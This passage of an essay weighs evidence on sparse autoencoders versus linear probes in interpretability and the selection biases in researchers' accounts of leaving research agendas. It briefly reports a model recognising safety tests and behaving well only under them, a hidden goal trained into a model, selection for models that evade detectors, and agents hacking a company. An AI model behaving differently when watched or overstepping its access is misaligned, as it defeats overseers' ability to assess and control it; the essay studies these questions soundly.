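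This is a good objection to treating the result as proof that SAEs don't find a model's concepts. It is a weaker defense of SAEs as a safety tool, since people who monitor a model will often want to detect what they consider harmful rather than what the model does. The team conceded that it had become much less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe out of distribution.

It also described its probing results as "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". Other projects had influenced it too. In those, SAEs had done poorly at probing, at making a model forget dangerous knowledge and at steering a model's behaviour. They rarely beat proper baselines, and when they did, it was mostly in niche settings such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text.

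A rough calculation shows why one negative result wouldn't settle whether SAEs are practically useful. Suppose an outsider is 50% confident that they are, and expects a useful method to lose to simple baselines on 60% of tasks and a useless one to lose on 95%. One loss lowers the outsider's confidence to 39%, and four independent losses lower it to 14%.

Under the same assumptions, which use invented percentages, a useful method wins 40% of the time and a useless one 5%, so a single win would raise the probability that the method is useful from 14% to 56%. That explains why people argue so much about which successes count. But a researcher who tried a useless method on 20 tasks would have a 64% chance of at least one win, so a success found by searching across tasks is much weaker evidence than a success on a task chosen in advance.

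### Kantamneni and colleagues' wider comparison

The harmful-intent test covered a single concept. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions included whether a headline had appeared on the front page of a newspaper and whether one statement logically followed from another.

They wanted to know whether SAEs would help someone who already had good tools. For each dataset, they trained five standard kinds of classifier on the model's activations, picked the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the process. If SAEs are useful, the score should go up. Choosing on validation data matters because a researcher who trains dozens of SAE probes and reports whichever does best on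 the test data will find some wins by luck.

With plenty of balanced data, the process chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit there. They thought SAEs would help in harder conditions, and tested four:

- Scarce data, with as few as two training examples.
- Unbalanced data, where as few as 5% of the examples had one of the two answers.
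- Wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped at random.
- Shifted data, where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language.

SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of them, and often did worse than a standard probe on the shifted data.

To find out why, the researchers examined some individual latents. One task was to recognise the phrase "living room". The eight latents that best separated its training examples included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved performance on shifted data by 0.024. In this case, at least, some of the SAE's poor performance came from latents related to the training examples only by accident.

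Several promising results disappeared when the researchers improved the competing methods. SAE probes did much better once they could use every part of a prompt instead of only its end, but most of the advantage went away when standard probes could do the same. SAEs also revealed faults in datasets, as they had at DeepMind. Standard probes could reveal the same faults if researchers looked at the texts that activated them most, though this took more work.

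The researchers said they had wanted SAEs to succeed, which makes it less likely that they tested them half-heartedly. Whether reluctance to reach a negative conclusion makes testimony more reliable is a separate question.

Their result isn't a fully independent confirmation of the DeepMind team's. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-authored both studies. The main experiments in both also used the same model family, probed the same layer, and relied on Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs that DeepMind had released in 2024. A defect in those SAEs would have affected both studies. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this worry by repeating their core experiments on a Llama model from Meta, with SAEs that a different group had trained.

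According to Smith and colleagues, however, researchers at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting misuse of biology. Those probes could use the whole prompt, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes did not consistently beat standard probes when both could do so.

### What the team deprioritized

The March 2025 decision covered "fundamental SAE research", meaning work to understand and improve SAEs. The team also expected little from closely related methods such as transcoders, which imitate what a part of the model computes instead of reconstructing its activations. It speculated that the field had invested too much in SAEs.

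The team continued to use SAEs and to work on interpretability. It planned to compare models before and after training, to study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and to interpret models that reason at length before answering. In the terms introduced earlier, this was mainly "something else is better" and partly "it did not work for us". The team said it couldn't tell which problems with SAEs were fundamental and which were fixable.

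This distinction was easy to lose in retelling. Two months later, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) opened with DeepMind's decision and argued that the whole field had failed. The article exists in two versions with the same date. In the version on the website of the publication AI Frontiers, DeepMind's researchers were "deprioritizing work on sparse autoencoders", but in the newsletter version, Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability".

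The website is right. The newsletter misstated both who had made the decision (it said the company instead of a group of its researchers) and what they had decided to leave. Its later paragraph on SAEs gives the narrower account, but an outsider who read only the opening would have wrongly thought that a leading laboratory had given up on the field, and might have updated their views on that basis.

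The rest of the article doesn't depend on the mistake. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that AI models are complex systems, like the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking each molecule. They also doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-scale model into an explanation short enough to understand without losing the rare cases where the danger lies. They list earlier techniques that caused excitement and then disappointed. Hendrycks isn't neutral, since the article recommends representation engineering, a rival approach he has worked on. But that approach also manipulates a model's internals, so the disagreement is about how finely to describe them.

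### SAEs with random parts

Saliency maps, one of the disappointing techniques on that list, are supposed to highlight the parts of an image that led to a model's decision. Some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random numbers, so they could hardly have been showing what the model had learned. Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar test on SAEs in 2026.

They began with artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time to produce activations. Then they trained four leading types of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once. Matching these settings to the data gave the SAEs more help than anyone can give them with a real model.

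When every direction was equally common, three of the four types of sparse autoencoder recovered almost none of them, though their reconstructions accounted for about 67% of the variation in the data. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation, so the usual measure of quality did not distinguish TopK from the others. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common, so they may miss a rare concept such as deception.

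TopK's success suggests that some of the failure comes from the design of particular SAEs rather than from the idea itself. DeepMind's Gemma Scope used JumpReLU, one of the three types that did badly here. If other types work much better on real models, the DeepMind team's experience reflects its tools more than the agenda. But 43% is still a poor result under generous conditions, and real concepts are unlikely to be random directions that occur independently of one another.

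In the second part of the study, Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on real models, alongside versions in which some components had to stay at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a language model's explanations of latents hold up, as judged automatically | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
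| Editing what the model knows | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The partly random versions score almost as well, so a good score on these measures can't show that an SAE has found the model's concepts.

One of the crippled versions is less random than it sounds, however. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Within that limit, training can still move a direction until it has a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting value. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to zero, so 0.6 leaves room to learn a great deal. This version's good scores could therefore reflect real learning. The versions with completely frozen components are a stricter test.

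The study comes from a different group, so it adds more to the case against SAEs than another paper from the same group would. But it mainly undermines the measures that earlier SAE research used to show progress. Researchers who stayed with SAEs because each new design scored better had less reason for optimism than they thought.

### The December 2025 pivot

The DeepMind team came to a similar view of its own work. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving its SAEs' scores on such measures. He learned more when the team began asking what the technique could do.

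In December 2025 the team generalised this into a policy. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team would choose problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and measure progress by "proxy tasks", tests on today's models that stand in for the real goal. The paper recommended that researchers start with the simplest methods and develop complicated ones only if the simple ones fail. It also recommended that anyone exploring out of curiosity stop after a set period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that would confirm the finding.

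So the newsletter's sentence was wrong in May but closer to the truth by December, when the team no longer pursued what many people mean by mechanistic interpretability. It still wasn't accurate, because the team continued to work with models' internals.

Its leading example came from Anthropic, which tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one suggesting a test and one suggesting real use. Subtracting that difference while the model ran made it less inclined to treat the situation as a test, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this very simple method, called steering, although the DeepMind team said it would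 once have expected them to.

The team acknowledged that the subtracted pattern might contain something related to misbehaviour as well as to tests, so that removing it caused some of the 8%, but they didn't think it did. Either way, this is another case in which researchers already knew what they were looking for, which is where SAEs have done worst.

SAEs have done better when researchers didn't know in advance what they were looking for. The team credits SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to extract a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The team notes that in the second case the investigators had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some of the solutions amounted to a sophisticated search of that data. It also mentions a study in which SAEs detected personal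 information better than the alternatives, except on English-only data.

Nanda's summary was that SAEs are "pretty great" for forming hypotheses about what is happening in a model, but do worse than steering and linear probes when the concept is known. This is more favourable than the March post alone suggests, and Nanda had less reason than most to defend SAEs.

### New SAEs from people who had left

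Nine months after deprioritizing SAE research, the Google DeepMind team released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of SAEs and transcoders for every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million parameters to 27 billion. The team said in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritized "fundamental research" on such tools but hoped other people would find them useful.

The release drew on what the team had learned. Every SAE for a base model had a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat version, an approach that had helped in the harmful-intent experiments. In training, the team penalized latents that were active too often, a problem it had also worked on in the March post, and used a technique called Matryoshka training, which Smith and colleagues had singled out as a sign of progress.

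The *Gemma Scope 2* technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described the release as a response to "a surge of recent work using SAEs". All six of its authors had signed the March post. An outsider who counted them as having abandoned SAEs would have been right about their research priorities, because they had stopped trying to improve the method for its own sake. But the count would have been misleading about their behaviour, because they thought SAEs useful enough to spend a good deal of effort supplying them to others.

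The surge is also some evidence that the field had not lost interest. It can't show that the work was valuable, because researchers use tools that are free and ready-made. This limitation was the original argument for looking at proxy tasks.

In May 2026, Decode Research, which is outside the company, released SAEs for the next generation of models, Gemma 4. They are listed on Neuronpedia (2026), a website where people can browse models' latents. The site has also added newer methods, including natural language autoencoders, which put a model's activations into words. An undated critique of the pragmatic approach, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the descriptions may be made up. If so, the successors to SAEs have problems of their own, and some are harder to check.

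Elsewhere, researchers have tended to move to related methods. Anthropic's researchers trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, which have much in common with SAEs. Whether they have stayed with the agenda depends on how broadly one defines it. The DeepMind team expected transcoders to have the same strengths and weaknesses as SAEs, so in its view Anthropic's researchers had stayed. It also thought that anyone who already has trained transcoders should use them as a standard tool.

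Teams that cut back on SAEs have little reason to say so. A team that simply stops publishing about them may have lost confidence in them, run out of money or been given other work. DeepMind's announcement is therefore weak evidence of how many other teams made the same choice.

### The case for ambitious interpretability

The most direct reply to the December announcement came from Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was speaking for himself. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he defended the goal of fully understanding neural networks. He compared partial methods to debugging a program with print statements, which give a few misleading clues at a time, whereas a debugger shows at once how many of one's assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to be very different from today's models, so a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any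 time. Researchers who understand why it works are more likely to foresee the failure.

Gao disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can test an explanation of part of a model by replacing that part with the explanation's predictions and checking whether the model still performs well. He wrote that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest of these tests. He took this as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though a sceptic could conclude that the goal is out of reach.

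Gao's evidence of progress came from circuit sparsity rather than SAEs. In circuit sparsity, researchers train new models with very few connections so that their workings are simpler from the start. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification, which Tan had still considered the most interesting one in any language model, contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao said his team could now explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admitted that the comparison is awkward, because the earlier researchers were explaining an existing model, while his team had built a new one designed to be easier to explain.

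Gao, who had earlier led OpenAI's work on training SAEs for GPT-4, still pursues the goal that made SAEs attractive, but with a different method. Nanda's team gave up that goal and kept SAEs as a tool. Asking Gao and Nanda whether they still believe in SAEs would not reveal this difference.

A commenter sceptical of Gao's goal argued that AI systems contain too much detail for any person to understand fully, and that answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If Gao would settle for robust but imperfect answers, the commenter didn't see why he called this ambitious rather than pragmatic. The commenter liked most of the research Gao recommended, though, and thought they might disagree very little about what to do.

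Another commenter gave a different reason for seeking a deep understanding of models. If developers use a simple detector to decide which models to keep, they also select for models whose bad behaviour the detector misses. A deep enough understanding would let them correct the cause of that behaviour. The selection problem applies to linear probes in particular, however well they did on harmful requests, because none of the tests involved a model under pressure to avoid detection.

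Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* also expresses confidence that researchers can understand advanced models. Goodfire's business depends on this being true, so an outsider should discount its optimism. The DeepMind team considered a similar suspicion about itself, that it had become pragmatic to prove its worth to Google. It denied this, saying it had a lot of autonomy.

### Disagreements about results and about goals

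The two sides mostly agree about what the experiments found. Nearly everyone accepts that SAEs usually do worse than linear probes when a researcher already has a concept in mind and good examples of it. The two sides still disagree about how often SAEs reveal something that simpler methods, such as reading what a model writes before it answers, would have missed, and about whether SAEs' reconstruction errors can be fixed. The DeepMind team saw no sign of the errors going away, while the TopK result suggests that some designs have been much worse than others. More experiments could settle both questions.

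More experiments would help less to resolve disagreements about what SAEs are for. After the March post, one of the developers of SHIFT, a method that uses SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on irrelevant information, explained why he had changed his views less than others had. He had never expected SAEs to give a complete and accurate account of a model, and had always looked for uses that needed only a vague one. He thought people who had expected a complete account probably did need to change their views a lot. The same results could therefore reasonably lead one researcher to abandon SAEs and another to keep working on them.

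He also attributed only about 35% of the value of interpretability to discovering problems nobody had anticipated, and suspected that Nanda and others attributed nearly all of it to that. He saw more value in correcting a model's reasoning when nobody can collect data that isolates the fault. For example, SHIFT had removed a classifier's reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender. He conceded that deleting certain words also worked well in that test, which made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder problems. Someone replied that in practice developers could usually collect the data if they put as much effort into it as into interpretability.

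The other large difference is the time horizon. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about 10 years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that powerful AI arrives in two to five years. One of Gao's supporters thought a research programme should count as promising if it could produce useful results after 10 years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. By that standard, SAEs or their successors could be worth pursuing even if they do worse than other methods in every comparison today.

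Critics of the pragmatic approach also object to using proxy tasks to choose research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability methods have to beat simpler ones on a task to survive, the survivors will be the methods that do well on tasks, not the ones that produce understanding. Wentworth made the same kind of complaint about researchers who stay where they can produce results.

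The team accepted part of this. It agreed that some of the field should do undirected research, though its members disagreed about how much. But it thought that curiosity already draws more researchers to such work than its value justifies, and that people more often stick with an unproductive idea too long than give up on it too soon. It gave no figures to support this impression. It also admitted that it couldn't easily tell whether too many people were working on ambitious reverse-engineering, which is what a funder would most want to know when deciding whether to follow the team out of that work.

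## Which leavers are heard

Daniel Tan and Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained their reasons publicly, but few leavers do, and those who do are not a random sample. An outsider who reads farewell posts to learn why people abandon an agenda therefore has to allow for selection in who explains their reasons, as well as in who stays.

Suppose ten researchers leave an agenda, six because they stopped believing in it and four for other reasons, such as a better salary or a partner's new job. People with an argument to make are more likely to write, so suppose each of the six has a 50% chance of publishing an account and each of the four has a 10% chance. On average, that produces 3 accounts from people who stopped believing in the agenda and 0.4 from the others. The first group then writes about 88% of the public accounts, although it makes up 60% of the people who left.

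The same calculation is easier with odds. The odds that a leaver has lost belief are 6 to 4, or 1.5. Leavers who lost belief are five times as likely to write, so the odds among public accounts are 7.5, which again gives a share of 88%. The two publishing rates affect this share only through their ratio. If the rates were 5% and 1%, outsiders would see a tenth as many posts, but 88% would still come from leavers who lost belief.

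Confidentiality or the fear of offending colleagues can reverse the skew. A researcher who lost belief because of unpublished results may not be allowed to describe them, and may not want to tell friends that their work is hopeless. Someone who leaves because of a partner's new job can write a warm farewell without upsetting anybody. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which 5% of those who lost belief write about leaving, compared with 20% of the others.

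| Of those who lost belief, share who write | Of the others, share who write | Public accounts that report lost belief | Silent leavers who lost belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 88% | 45% |
| 10% | 10% | 60% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 27% | 64% |

In the first row, then, a leaver's silence is weak evidence for the agenda, and in the last row it is weak evidence against it. An outsider who doesn't know which row applies can't interpret the silence.

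This bias also distorts comparisons between agendas. Suppose 100 people leave an agenda whose researchers talk freely, as in the first row, and 100 leave one that a company keeps confidential, as in the last row. In each group, 60 leavers have lost belief in their agenda. The open agenda produces 30 public accounts of lost belief and the confidential one produces 3, so anyone counting critical posts would think the open agenda was doing far worse.

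### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

There seem to be no figures of this kind for alignment researchers, but psychologists have collected some on a related change of mind. In 2016 the social psychologist Dana Carney said she no longer believed her own findings on "power posing", the idea that certain postures change people's feelings, behaviour and hormones. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Right Side of Wrong*, she cited small effects, a tiny sample and p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result).

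Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, described in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021). In an open call, the organisers invited psychologists to explain in writing why they had lost confidence in a study they had published. The study had to report a new empirical finding, the doubt had to concern its main result and come mainly from a flaw in the theory or method, and the researcher had to take responsibility for the error. The project also included an anonymous online survey that asked scientists whether they had ever lost confidence in one of their own findings.

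The call produced statements about 13 studies, but those about seven of the studies arrived only after the organisers had posted a draft of their paper. Two of the 13 came from organisers of the project. The survey suggested that such doubts were much more common. Of 316 respondents, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% weren't sure whether their case counted. The loss of confidence was public in only 17% of the cases they described, usually in a later paper, a talk or a social media post that nobody had linked to the original article.

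Those who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

- 68% did not feel sure enough of their doubts.
- 46% thought correction unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention.
- 33% worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings.
- 25% knew of no suitable place to publish the correction.
- 25% didn't know how best to explain it.
- 24% worried about how others would see it.

Fear for one's reputation comes last on this list, although people may be reluctant to admit to it even anonymously. The most common reason was uncertainty. If the same is true in alignment, the people who publish their reasons for leaving an agenda will be more certain than the average leaver.

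The project also shows how public accounts can misrepresent why people change their minds. All 13 statements concern the researchers' own mistakes, because the call excluded people who had lost confidence in their results only after other teams failed to replicate them. In the survey, only 56% of those who had lost confidence blamed a mistake or poor judgment by the researchers. Someone who read only the statements would overestimate how often psychologists change their minds by finding their own errors.

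The percentages are rough. Rohrer and colleagues advertised the survey on Twitter, mailing lists and Facebook pages, including a discussion group about psychological methods. People who worry about errors were probably more likely to answer, which would make 44% too high. They may also be unusually willing to admit mistakes, which would make 17% too high as well. One of the project's researchers wrote for Social Science Space that the sample did not allow precise estimates.

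### How far a finding resembles an agenda

A published finding is a claim about something that has already happened, and it can contain a specific error. One of the 13 statements came from Julia Strand, who found that a programming error had delayed the timer in one condition of her experiment and produced the effect she had reported. Giving up on an agenda is usually a judgment about what future work would achieve, and there is seldom a specific error to point to. Researchers who leave an agenda are therefore even more likely to feel too unsure to say anything.

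In other ways, speaking should be easier for alignment researchers. Of the survey's respondents who had lost confidence, 52% cited questionable research practices such as p-hacking, and admitting to those is more embarrassing than saying that a reasonable approach didn't work. Alignment researchers also have forums where they can post an informal essay, so the lack of a venue matters less.

Worry about coauthors could affect alignment researchers more than psychologists. Disowning an agenda may mean telling former teammates that they are wasting their careers, whereas a psychologist who disowns an old paper can stay on good terms with coauthors who have moved on to other subjects.

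It is also easier for outsiders to see that someone has abandoned an agenda than that someone has lost confidence in a finding. A psychologist can lose confidence in a finding and keep the same job and topic, so nobody notices. Someone who abandons an agenda eventually stops publishing on it, so outsiders can often count the leavers, even silent ones, and learn at least how many have not explained why they left.

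The 17% therefore suggests that much doubt goes unreported, but it is a poor estimate of how many leavers explain themselves. If 17% of the six leavers who lost belief in the worked example published accounts, and a tenth of the other four still did, 72% of the accounts would report lost belief. That is closer to the true 60% than the original 88%, but only because more of the disillusioned leavers would stay silent.

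### Confidentiality

MIRI kept most of its research private for safety reasons, and AI companies do so for both safety and commercial reasons. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories gave few details. This is what one would expect if their complaint was true, but the lack of detail left readers unable to judge the concerns.

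Companies still restrict what safety researchers may share. In October 2026, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reported that Anthropic would give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except on some subjects, including the design of its models. METR had also taken part in a pilot at OpenAI, and said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

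These restrictions are well documented. Their effect on what leavers say about research agendas is harder to establish, but they could hide good reasons for leaving. Suppose a researcher hopes to make AI safe by monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, and then learns that her employer is developing a model that writes out much less of it. She might abandon the agenda for this excellent reason but be unable to mention it, so outsiders would see only that she had changed topic.

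### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Willison (2024) quotes the main passage. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all the equity they had already earned, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

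A post from the same month, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. It pointed out that because they couldn't mention the agreement, others could easily take their silence to mean they had no serious criticisms.

OpenAI soon withdrew most of the terms. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. The company also said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former employees from it, except where the company had also promised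 not to criticise them.

At first only five people confirmed publicly that OpenAI had released them, and the post suggested that the company might have left others out. Piper replied in the comments that she was confident it had released nearly everyone. She had heard from many former employees and was not surprised that most had made no announcement. One commenter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, gave a reason for the silence. The company had lifted the commenter's ban on criticism but apparently not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so the commenter asked for permission before mentioning it. Later employees received a differently worded email and may not have had this problem.

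It is less clear whom the agreement silenced. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when asked why, according to *OpenAI Exodus*. In April 2025 he was one of twelve former employees who asked a court to hear their criticisms of OpenAI. The agreement may have kept him quiet before then, but he may have had other reasons for waiting. A former OpenAI employee who had signed the agreement and now worked at METR commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that they could not recall the financial penalties ever affecting a decision. They thought signing had probably had some effect, though, because they wanted laboratories to trust them to keep their word.

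The terms also banned criticism of the company, which is different from criticism of a research agenda. An OpenAI researcher who dropped one agenda for another but stayed at the company would not have received the exit paperwork. One who left could perhaps have written that a technique didn't work and still kept to the agreement, though a cautious person might have avoided the subject if the technique was central to the company's safety plans.

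The leavers who did speak out also mostly talked about the company. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing, and said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that the twelve former employees accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. Most of them had worked on safety or policy. Their testimony may be important evidence about OpenAI, but outsiders can only guess whether they had lost faith in their research.

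One of the twelve, Todor Markov, told Goldman that a large part of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if the lawsuit succeeded. Former employees who hold shares therefore have a reason to keep quiet even if no clause requires it. Markov spoke anyway, but by then he worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

### Colleagues and funders

The commenter from METR thought that other pressures mattered more than the non-disparagement clause. One was that criticism based on anything a person had seen inside a laboratory would break a separate confidentiality agreement. Another was that the laboratory could respond informally, by becoming less willing to collaborate, enforcing its confidentiality rules more strictly, or making life harder for the critic's colleagues. The commenter added that many researchers would rather be neutral experts than advocates. This is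 one person's experience, but the commenter had worked both inside and outside a laboratory.

A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how hard it is to verify such pressure. The company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, more than once, and that it did not fire people for raising concerns.

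Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes a letter in which the three wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". The three had an interest in saying so, and their colleagues have not confirmed it publicly, though they wouldn't if they were afraid. The fear would be understandable even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and employees who don't know what is allowed may tell outsiders less.

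The evidence about funders is weaker still. Alignment is a small field, so a researcher who gives up on one agenda may need the same funder to pay for the next, and may not want to say that the last grant was wasted. But a researcher seeking money for something new also has a reason to exaggerate the old agenda's failure, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Abram Demski, for one, criticised MIRI's secrecy while he was looking for funding.

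### Attention

Speaking out can also be rewarded with attention. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with dire warnings about where the technology was heading. KJZZ reported that the resignation caught the attention of lawmakers and others outside the field, a response few researchers could expect to a paper.

Psychologists who admit mistakes can also benefit from doing so. Rohrer and colleagues found that public comments on their project were overwhelmingly positive, and they offered contributors a publication as a reward. They suspect that researchers overestimate how much admitting a mistake would damage their reputations. But the project's website had about 4,700 page views and its call for statements produced only 13, so a friendly reception and a publication were not enough to persuade most doubters to come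 forward.

The attention is documented, but it is more likely to affect which accounts people hear about than to motivate anyone to change their mind. "I have lost faith in this field" is a better story than "a simpler method did slightly better on my task", so readers may pass it on more often. The newsletter that misreported Google DeepMind's decision about SAEs made it sound more dramatic than it was.

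If readers are three times as likely to come across an account of lost belief as any other account, the odds in the worked example rise from 7.5 to 22.5. About 96% of the accounts they see will then report lost belief, although four in ten leavers had other reasons.

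## Whether leavers' judgments are biased

Even if every leaver published an account, outsiders would still have to decide how much to trust these accounts. In the threshold model, people who leave a promising agenda underestimate it on average, simply through bad luck. Leavers may also have motives or gaps in their knowledge that lower their opinion further.

### Justifying the decision

A researcher who has just abandoned five years of work might find it comforting to think the work was hopeless. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, proposed in the 1950s, predicts that she will come to think so. According to the theory, people feel discomfort when their thoughts conflict and often relieve it by changing one of them. The agenda's good points conflict with her decision to leave it, so she may start to play them down.

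Since 1956 psychologists have tested this idea with an experiment called the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall, which for decades looked like good evidence that choosing changes what people like.

In 2010 Chen and Risen pointed out that the same pattern would appear if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a researcher rates each of two agendas 6 out of 10, but her ratings are imprecise, and her settled opinion of each is equally likely to be 5 or 7. She chooses the one she prefers, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally. The four possible pairs of opinions are equally likely, and in three of them the agenda she chooses is a 7. The chosen agenda therefore averages 6.5 and the rejected one 5.5. If she then rates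 both again accurately, a gap of one point appears on average, although her opinions haven't changed.

One correction is to have a second group finish both ratings before choosing. Their choice can't have affected their ratings, so any extra gap in the first group must come from choosing. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies, with 2,191 participants, that had removed the problem in this or a similar way. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that publication bias explained it. So people do justify their choices afterwards, to a modest degree.

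Suppose that choosing whether to stay or leave moved researchers' estimates by 0.4 of their spread, which is four points in the first case of the threshold model. The leavers' average would fall from 9% to 5%, and the stayers' would rise from 25% to 29%, since they have made a choice too. The gap between the groups would grow from about 16 points to about 24, and selection would still account for two thirds of it. Even this probably overstates the effect of dissonance, because the usual measure in these experiments adds the rise in the chosen item's rating to the fall in the rejected item's. The change in how leavers rate the abandoned agenda would be only part of that total.

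*Does choice change preferences?* describes the effect as requiring no new information, only the act of choosing. Leavers do get new information, at least from their next agenda. A researcher who speaks more harshly of her old agenda a year after leaving may have learned something, or may only be revealing the opinion that made her leave.

A much larger study casts doubt on another classic demonstration of dissonance. In the induced-compliance paradigm, students write an essay against their own opinion. Those who feel free to refuse are supposed to change their minds more than those told to write it, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries for *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. Most of those assigned such an essay had to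 argue for higher tuition fees.

The students told that it was up to them felt freer to refuse, but they ended up no more favourable to the policy than the others (2.60 against 2.66, with higher numbers meaning more support). Students who argued for the policy did support it more than those who wrote on a neutral topic, who averaged 2.14, a difference of 0.26 standard deviations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers thought this tended to support the core of the theory. The difference could also arise because people who think up arguments for a view find some of them convincing.

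A researcher who writes a long post explaining why she left may persuade herself a little. But her former colleagues write papers and grant proposals in favour of the agenda, and should be just as susceptible. The students also remained opposed to the policy on the whole. Those who had chosen to argue for it averaged 3.35 on a broader measure made up of nine-point scales, well below the midpoint.

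Vaidis and colleagues avoided survivorship bias in their own study. Earlier experimenters had often discarded participants who would not write the essay as instructed, sometimes about 20% of a group. People with the strongest opinions are the most likely to refuse and the least likely to change their minds, so discarding them makes the remaining group look easier to persuade. In the new study, the results were much the same with or without these participants.

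None of these experiments involved anything like giving up a career. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary on the replication, argues for studying cases outside the laboratory, such as military conscription and fraternity hazing. Those are closer to a commitment that requires sacrifice, but they concern people who went through with it, so they are a better guide to stayers than to leavers.

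### Generalising from one project

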